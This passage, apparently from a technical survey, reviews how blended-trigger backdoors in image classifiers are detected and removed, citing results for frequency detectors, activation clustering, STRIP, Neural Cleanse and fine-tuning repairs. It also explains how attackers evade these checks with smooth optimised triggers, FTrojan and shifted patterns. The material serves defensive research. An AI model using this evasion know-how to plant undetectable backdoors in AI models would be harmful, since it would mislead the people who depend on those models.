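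Noise is easier to find this way than its low visibility suggests, because an average of many photographs is very smooth. If neighbouring pixels in a CIFAR-10 photograph typically differ by 20 levels, they would differ by only about 0.3 levels in an average of 5,150 images. If 0.3% of the training set is poisoned, noise blended at an opacity of 0.2 adds differences of about 0.6 levels. The target class's average would then be about twice as rough as the others, which a program could measure even if nobody could see it.

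The check works even better for a white patch in a fixed corner. With 0.3% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the patch would brighten the nine pixels it covers in the average image by about 4 levels, compared with 1.5 for the cartoon's outline.

Several things can hide the pattern from this check. With Adaptive Blend's fainter, incomplete pattern, only about 2.5% of the contrast remains after averaging at 5% poisoning. If the attacker blends the pattern into images of different sizes before they are cropped, the copies no longer line up. An attacker could also shift the pattern slightly from image to image, though this might make it harder for the network to learn. The check can also raise false alarms, because logos or dates that photographers add to genuine pictures survive averaging too.

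### Traces in fine detail

A *discrete cosine transform* (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of cosine waves, from broad ones that capture gradual changes in brightness to fine ones that capture differences between neighbouring pixels. In ordinary photographs, the broad waves are strong and the fine ones weak. Zeng, Park and colleagues compared the waves in clean and triggered images in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021). They found that all the triggers they examined, including a blended Hello Kitty image, strengthened the fine waves.

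They suggest that blending does this because it combines two unrelated images, which increases the differences between neighbouring pixels. This can't be the whole explanation. The transform of a mixture is the mixture of the two transforms, so if $P_x$ and $P_k$ are the average squared strengths of a wave in the photographs and the pattern, an unrelated blend has

$$P_{x'} = (1-\alpha)^2 P_x + \alpha^2 P_k$$

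This is larger than $P_x$ only if

$$\frac{P_k}{P_x} > \frac{2-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

Blending a pattern into a photograph at an opacity of 0.2 increases the image's high-frequency power only if the pattern has more than 9 times as much of it as the photograph. At an opacity of 0.02, the pattern needs more than 99 times as much. Blending in another ordinary photograph at 0.2 would reduce high-frequency power by about a third. A cartoon with sharp outlines can increase it, and random noise certainly does, because its power is spread equally across all frequencies.

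By the same formula, the trace weakens as opacity falls. Suppose the finest waves have a typical strength of 5 in a photograph and 74 in the noise. Blending at an opacity of 0.2 makes their squared strength about nine times as large as in the original photograph, but blending at 0.02 makes it only about 5% larger. Zeng and colleagues do not give the opacity of their Hello Kitty trigger, so their detection rates may not apply to the faintest blends.

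One detector is a classifier trained to distinguish the frequency transforms of clean images from those of altered copies. The alterations were white or coloured rectangles, random noise, shadows, and faint blends with another image from the same dataset. For 32×32-pixel images, the classifier was a small network with six convolutional layers. For PubFig, a collection of 224×224-pixel photographs of public figures, a single layer of weights was enough, because a larger image contains more high-frequency components.

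The detector's training data did not include the triggers used in the test. It also needed no access to the poisoned classifier, unlike methods that look for a backdoor inside a trained model. Half of the test images were clean, so the false-alarm rates can be calculated from the reported accuracy. The last two columns give the results of a similar detector that used the pixels directly. All figures are percentages.

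| Dataset | Blended images found | False alarms | Found from pixels | False alarms from pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 2.3 | 30.9 | 1.9 |
| German traffic signs | 99.4 | 12.1 | 69.9 | 8.7 |
| PubFig | 100 | 1.4 | 91.8 | 67.3 |

The detector did much worse without the transform. Using pixels alone, it missed most of the blended CIFAR-10 images. On PubFig, it found most of the blended images but also flagged two thirds of the clean ones.

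A real training set contains far fewer poisoned images than this test. If 150 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images were poisoned, the detector would find about 144 of them but also flag about 1,150 clean ones. Of the flagged images, 11% would be poisoned, compared with 0.3% in a random sample. The trainer could also delete all the flagged images and lose less than 3% of the data.

Deleting the images the detector flags may not stop a larger attack. If 2,500 images were poisoned, the detector would miss about 93. Tajalli and colleagues achieved a success rate of 94.8% with 150 poisoned images, so 93 might be enough for a partly working backdoor. However, the trigger may also be least distinct in the images the detector misses.

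### Detectors trained on other datasets

A company with a suspicious dataset may have no clean images of the same kind in large numbers. Zeng and colleagues therefore trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, including a collection of Chinese traffic signs. They then tuned each detector on 100 clean images from the new dataset and 100 altered ones. These are the results for blended images, in percent, with false alarms in brackets:

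| Trained on | Tested on | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | German signs | 96.2 (63) | 45.7 (17) |
| CIFAR-10 | Chinese signs | 86.4 (76) | 92.0 (25) |
| German signs | Chinese signs | 88.9 (71) | 98.9 (33) |
| CIFAR-10 and German signs | Chinese signs | 89.7 (61) | 98.5 (29) |

The high detection rates before tuning are misleading because the detectors also flagged most of the clean images. Ordinary differences in sharpness or camera quality between datasets can look like traces of a trigger. Tuning reduced the false alarm rate to between 17% and 33%, but a trainer who deleted every flagged image would still lose a large part of the clean data.

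In one case, tuning made the detector miss more than half of the blended images, though it still found at least 95% of the images with each of the other triggers. Zeng and colleagues attribute the misses to the large difference between CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs.

### Smooth patterns

The detector relies on fine detail, so an attacker can try blending in a blurred picture that lacks such detail. Zeng and colleagues tested five simple blurred triggers made from patches and photographs, but the triggers' average success rate was only 75.5%, and clean accuracy averaged 76.3%, compared with 85.5% for a clean model.

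Optimising the pattern gave better results. The procedure starts from a blank image and repeatedly calculates which pixel changes would push a clean classifier towards one label, blurs those changes, and adds them to the trigger. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this smooth trigger succeeded on 97.3% of images and reduced clean accuracy by only one percentage point. A similar trigger for the German traffic signs succeeded on 97.9%, and the original detector found only 55.3% of the images that carried it. The attacker needs a trained classifier for a similar task, which the original blended attack did not require.

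The defender can also train the detector on smooth patterns. After Zeng and colleagues added images with the optimised CIFAR-10 trigger to the training data, the detector found an average of 89.4% of images with blurred triggers it had not seen. Training on simple blurred patterns did not generalise to new ones. Preparing for the stronger attack therefore helps, but the defender has to know how to create it.

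Fine waves can also carry a trigger designed to escape detection. In 2022, Wang, Yao and colleagues introduced FTrojan in *An Invisible Black-box Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*. It strengthens one medium and one fine wave in the image's colour channels, where changes are harder to see, and it succeeded on an average of 98.8% of images across five datasets. They report that it evaded or greatly weakened the defences they tried, including a search for anomalies among the waves, so this kind of check can miss triggers with fine detail. On CIFAR-10, FTrojan had a PSNR of 40.9 dB. The benchmark's Hello Kitty pattern would need an opacity as low as about 0.02 to match that.

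## Traces in the trained model

A blended image that passes every check on its pixels must still change the classifier's answer, so a defender who has the trained model can look for signs of that change. On CIFAR-10, blended images separate fairly clearly from clean ones inside the network, although the standard tests don't always detect them. The best repair methods cut the trigger's success rate from almost 100% to a few percent or less, but several that work on one dataset fail on another.

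### Grouping images by their activations

The last layer of a classifier turns an image's activations, a list of 512 numbers in a ResNet18, into a score for each class. A backdoored classifier labels a real image of a bird and a poisoned image of a truck "bird" for different reasons, so their activations may differ.

*Activation clustering* looks for this difference. The defender trains a network on the suspicious data, runs every training image through it and records the activations just before the last layer. For each label, the k-means algorithm then uses these activations to split the images into two clusters. It starts from two centres, assigns each image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing. A clean class tends to split into two clusters of similar size. If one cluster is much smaller, the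 defender removes it and trains again.

*Spectral signatures* ranks the images of a class instead of splitting them. If $h_i$ is the activations of image $i$, $\bar h$ the class average and $v$ the direction in which the activations vary most, the score is

$$s_i = \big((h_i - \bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The defender removes the images with the highest scores.

How well either method works depends on the share $q$ of the target class that is poisoned. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging* (2026) gives this share as

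$$q = \frac{\rho}{c + \rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the poisoning rate and $c$ the class's original share of the dataset. In CIFAR-10, where $c$ is 10%, a poisoning rate of 0.3% gives a share of 3%, and a rate of 10% gives half.

If the trigger shifts the activations by a distance $D$ along $v$, genuine images lie $qD$ from the class average and poisoned images lie $(1-q)D$ from it. When 3% of the class's images are poisoned, they are about 32 times as far from the average as the genuine ones. But so few images add little to the variation within the class, so $v$ may instead follow an ordinary difference between birds. When half the images are poisoned, both groups are equally far from the average and the score cannot separate them.

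*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering* tests this last case with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. A random poisoned image scored higher than a random clean one only 54.5% of the time, which is close to chance, and clustering flagged no poisoned images. The two clusters were probably about the same size, which the method treats as a sign of a clean class. The problem doesn't depend on the type of trigger. With 5% of CIFAR-100 poisoned, poisoned images make up 83% of the target class, so a defender who removed the smaller cluster might discard the genuine images.

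*NCCR* (2025) reports much better results. Activation clustering had a detection score of 0.987 out of 1 for Blended on CIFAR-10 and 0.998 on the German traffic signs. But the attacks came from BackdoorBox, whose default "Blended" trigger for CIFAR is a faint white patch in a corner, so these scores may be weak evidence of how well the method detects a whole-image pattern. In one set of tests in *RPP*, activation clustering found from 9.3% to 97.8% of the poisoned samples, depending on which of ten attacks produced them.

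Blended images with correct labels seem harder to filter out. *SAGE* (2026) describes a way to clean a training set by comparing its images with verified examples. Its tests include a clean-label version of Blended that poisons 10% of one CIFAR-10 class, or 500 images. After cleaning with SAGE, the trigger still succeeded on 46.2% of test images. Activation clustering and SPECTRE, a refinement of spectral signatures, left the success rate even higher. FLARE reduced it more than SAGE did, but left the classifier with only 46% to 55% clean accuracy across the attacks tested.

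### How far apart the two groups lie

In their October 2026 study, Tajalli and colleagues measured the separation directly, using their knowledge of which images were poisoned. Their *silhouette score* compares each image's average distance $a$ to its own group with its average distance $b$ to the other group:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

An image that is on average 5 units from its own group and 10 from the other scores 0.5. The final score is the average over all images. A value near 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, 0 means they overlap, and a negative value means images tend to lie closer to the other group.

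| Dataset | Blend, 5% poisoned | Blend, 0.3% | BadNets, 5% | BadNets, 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.473 | 0.276 | 0.507 | 0.355 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.435 | 0.379 | 0.511 | 0.462 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.339 | 0.423 | 0.295 | 0.463 |
| Imagenette | 0.022 | 0.097 | 0.588 | 0.260 |

At 5% poisoning on CIFAR-10, blended images are almost as distinct inside the network as images with an opaque patch. Poisoning fewer images lowers this distinctness score on CIFAR-10 but raises it on Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette, so a smaller attack isn't always better hidden.

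On Imagenette, Blend's silhouette score at 5% poisoning is close to zero, although the backdoor works on almost every image. The way Tajalli and colleagues calculate the score may explain part of this. They first reduce the 512 activations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data as a flat map, which doesn't preserve distances. Another of their measures uses the activations themselves and compares clean and triggered images along the directions that matter for classification. On Imagenette, this measure gives 1.60 for Blend and 1.78 for BadNets, a much smaller gap than in the silhouette scores. On CIFAR-10, Blend's value hardly changes between the two poisoning rates (2.05 and 2.08), so its lower silhouette score at 0.3% doesn't mean that the network reacts less to the trigger.

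Some attacks, such as Adaptive Blend, are designed to reduce this separation, but their success rates are less stable.

### Sensitive channels

A backdoor may also show up in the weights. Each layer of a convolutional network has many channels, one for each filter, and a backdoor could make a few of them unusually sensitive. Tajalli and colleagues calculated an upper limit on how strongly any channel can amplify a change in its input. For CIFAR-10, the highest value was 6.09 in a clean model, 6.49 in a model with Blend at 5% poisoning and 5.76 in one with Blend at 0.3%. Retraining the same attack with a different random seed typically changes this measure by about 17%, so the differences between these models are too small to attribute to Blend.

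Because they had the trigger, Tajalli and colleagues could also measure how much each channel reacts to it. They divided this reaction by the same channel's reaction in a clean model, because a strong overlay affects any network, and multiplied the result by the channel's sensitivity. The average over the last convolutional layer was 3.7 for Blend, 9.3 for WaNet and 16.2 for BadNets. By most similarity scores, Blend changes an image more than a small patch does, but its effect in this layer is much less concentrated.

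Across all ten attacks, a small change to the image did not predict small traces in the network. Tajalli and colleagues ranked 76 backdoored models by each measure and compared the rankings, with a correlation of 1 meaning the same order and −1 the reverse. Within each dataset, measures of the image had an average correlation of −0.09 with measures of the activations and −0.28 with measures of the channels. Different measures of the image agreed with each other much better, at 0.69.

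The negative correlations are weak evidence that attacks with less visible triggers leave larger traces. When Tajalli and colleagues pooled the datasets and allowed for the similarity between models with the same attack, the uncertainty ranges for both correlations included zero. They also compared different attacks, not different opacities of one attack, so a faint Hello Kitty trigger might well leave smaller traces than a more opaque one.

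### STRIP: overlaying other pictures

STRIP tests single images, so a defender can use it on a model that is already in service. It overlays many clean pictures on the image, one at a time, and classifies each mixture. A truck mixed with a cat, a ship or a horse should give varied or uncertain answers. If the truck carries a trigger that survives the mixing, the model keeps giving the target label. STRIP measures this as the average entropy of the predictions:

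$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j} p_{n,j}\,\log p_{n,j}$$

where $p_{n,j}$ is the probability of class $j$ for mixture $n$. Confident predictions have low entropy, so an unusually low $H$ suggests a trigger. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), which tests backdoor defences on compressed models, uses 100 mixtures per image and sets the limit at the lowest 5% of clean images. By design, about one clean image in twenty then looks suspicious.

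A faint trigger is less likely to work after the mixing. Averaging the two pictures equally halves the trigger's opacity, from 0.2 to 0.1 for the usual benchmark version. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, a CIFAR-10 model trained with the Hello Kitty trigger at opacity 0.2 gave the target label to only 21% of images when the opacity was 0.1. The model's answers would therefore vary much as they do for a clean image. If the program instead adds the pictures and caps each pixel value at 255, a faint pattern disappears wherever the sum reaches the cap, while a white patch stays white under any overlay.

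The scores in *NCCR* fit this explanation. STRIP scored 0.988 for BadNets and 0.742 for Blended on CIFAR-10, and 0.980 and 0.706 on the traffic signs. The explanation also applies if that Blended trigger was a faint patch. An attacker who raises the test opacity to make the backdoor more reliable also makes it easier for STRIP to detect. At a test opacity of 0.5, the trigger would still have an opacity of 0.25 after averaging, enough to activate a backdoor trained at 0.2.

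### Neural Cleanse: searching for a small trigger

Neural Cleanse needs neither poisoned nor triggered images. For each class $t$, it searches for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that together push clean images into that class, while keeping the mask as small as possible:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_i \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta\big((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot\Delta\big),\, t\big) + \lambda \sum_{u} m_u$$

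Here $m_u$ is the mask's opacity at pixel $u$, $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a large mask. A clean class should need a large mask, because the pattern has to hide most of the original object, such as a truck, and suggest one from the target class, such as a bird. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, the defender suspects a backdoor.

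The expression inside $F_\Theta$ is the blending formula with a separate opacity for each pixel, so Neural Cleanse could in principle find a blended trigger. The penalty on total mask weight makes this unlikely. An opaque 3×3 patch has a weight of 9, while a blend over all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR image at an opacity of 0.2 has a weight of about 205, which may not be small compared with the masks for clean classes. The penalty also favours a few strongly changed pixels over many faint ones. At an opacity of 0.02, the weight falls to about 20, but the search would still have to find a pattern spread over the whole image.

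Jindal and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on prompt-tuned CLIP models with four attacks, one of them Blended. A random backdoored model scored higher for suspicion than a random clean one 49.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. That figure covers all four attacks together, and the backdoor is in a small extra network added to CLIP, so an ordinary classifier with a blended trigger could give a different result.

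In the paper that introduced it, CLIP-Inspector reached 97.3%, and with a fixed threshold it classified 47 of 50 models correctly. For each class, it searches for a pattern that can change every pixel by up to four levels, without favouring small areas. It then checks how often the pattern works and how easily the search found it. The method needs access to the model's weights and about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can show unrelated things.

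The search can also take place inside the network. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, look for the smallest shift in the activations that moves every clean image into a given class. A whole-image pattern is then no harder to find than a patch, as long as its effect on the activations is small and consistent. They express the size of each shift in standard deviations from the average over all classes:

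| Dataset | Clean model, smallest shift | Blend, target class | Blend, next smallest | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | −1.48 | −2.60 | −0.47 | −2.0 |
| German traffic signs | −1.52 | −2.99 | −1.25 | −2.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −2.45 | −5.36 | −2.61 | −3.5 |

The target class stands out on all three datasets, but the poisoning rate was 10% and each dataset had only one clean model for comparison. The threshold differs between datasets, so a defender with a new dataset would have to choose a threshold without knowing what a backdoored model looks like.

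### Repairing the model

A defender who suspects a backdoor can discard the model, but may prefer to repair it if training was expensive. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on clean images. In 2020 tests by Truong and colleagues, this weakened whole-image triggers without reducing accuracy. But clean images don't contain the trigger, so this training doesn't directly correct the model's response to it. *Pruning* removes neurons or channels that seem to contribute to the backdoor. *Fine-pruning* removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, then fine-tunes the rest.

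Iwahana and colleagues compared eight existing defenses with their own. Their method fine-tunes the model on correctly labeled clean images, both unaltered and with the estimated trigger shift added to their activations. The defender has 5% of the training data as clean images, or 2,500 for CIFAR-10. Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP), which removes the most sensitive channels, needs no data. The table gives the blended trigger's success rate on a ResNet-18 in percent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

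| Method | How it works | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 99.91 (93.29) | 99.50 (93.85) |
| Fine-pruning | removes inactive neurons, then fine-tunes | 13.96 (93.11) | 97.84 (94.68) |
| CLP | removes the most sensitive channels | 30.46 (90.09) | 99.41 (92.26) |
| ANP | removes neurons sensitive to adversarial noise | 91.12 (89.72) | 96.87 (82.53) |
| RNP | finds backdoor neurons by unlearning clean images | 89.07 (93.43) | 83.75 (93.45) |
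| TSBD | resets weights that change most in unlearning | 3.66 (88.76) | 78.62 (93.47) |
| FT-SAM | fine-tunes towards weights that tolerate small changes | 4.50 (92.71) | 60.78 (94.57) |
| FST | fine-tunes while moving the last layer away from its old weights | 36.19 (93.11) | 17.73 (89.45) |
| SAU | fine-tunes on altered images that mislead the model | 0.84 (90.65) | 0.40 (94.03) |
| Iwahana and colleagues | fine-tunes with the estimated trigger shift | 1.69 (91.84) | 7.06 (93.39) |

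Only SAU and the new method brought the attack's success rate below 10% on both datasets. Fine-pruning worked fairly well on CIFAR-10 but barely lowered the rate on the traffic signs. CLP also failed on the traffic signs, which is consistent with the channel measurements, where Blend left no unusually sensitive channels to remove.

The results also depend on the network. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, SAU again reduced the success rate to 1.36%, with a clean accuracy of 88.60%. CLP reduced it to 5.68%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.11% to 47.62%. ANP and RNP lowered clean accuracy even further.

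Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, also gave the defender 5% clean data for repair on CIFAR-10, but used a different network. Fine-pruning cut Blended's success rate from 98.63% to 6.99%, and clean accuracy fell from 90.30% to 86.92%. NAD, which fine-tunes a copy of the model and then trains the original to imitate it, lowered the success rate to 5.48%, but clean accuracy fell to 75.97%. Fine-pruning removed more of the backdoor and reduced accuracy more than in the earlier study, so a defense's results may not hold for another network or other settings.

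Success rates after repair are measured only with the original trigger, so a low rate doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone. Abad and colleagues' alternative triggers still worked on models that NAD had apparently repaired.

### Keeping the backdoor out during training

A defender who trains the model, unlike someone who receives a finished one, can try to stop it from learning the backdoor. Zhu and colleagues add a small side branch from the input straight to the classifier. Early in training, this branch learns the trigger faster than the main network does, because a pattern shared by all poisoned images is simpler than the varied appearance of a real class such as birds. Extra terms in the loss then push the side branch and the main network to disagree, so that the side branch keeps the backdoor and the main network learns the ordinary classes. After training, the defender deletes the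 side branch.

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, this defense reduced the Blended attack's success rate to 0.01% and left clean accuracy at 89.06%, about one percentage point below the undefended model. The defense needs no clean data. When the side branch was used without the term that forces different predictions, the trigger still succeeded on more than 97% of images.

Other training-time defences gave mixed results in the same comparison. CBD, which also needs no clean data, lowered the success rate to 1.96%, with an accuracy of 87.48%. PDB, which uses 10% of the training data as trusted examples, lowered the success rate to 0.95% but cut accuracy to 80.90%. ESTI, which uses 1%, stopped BadNets completely, but Blended still succeeded on 64.54% of images.

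At the 10% poisoning rate in these tests, the side branch gets many examples of the trigger. With only 115 poisoned faces among 600,000, the branch might learn the pattern too slowly to keep it out of the main network.
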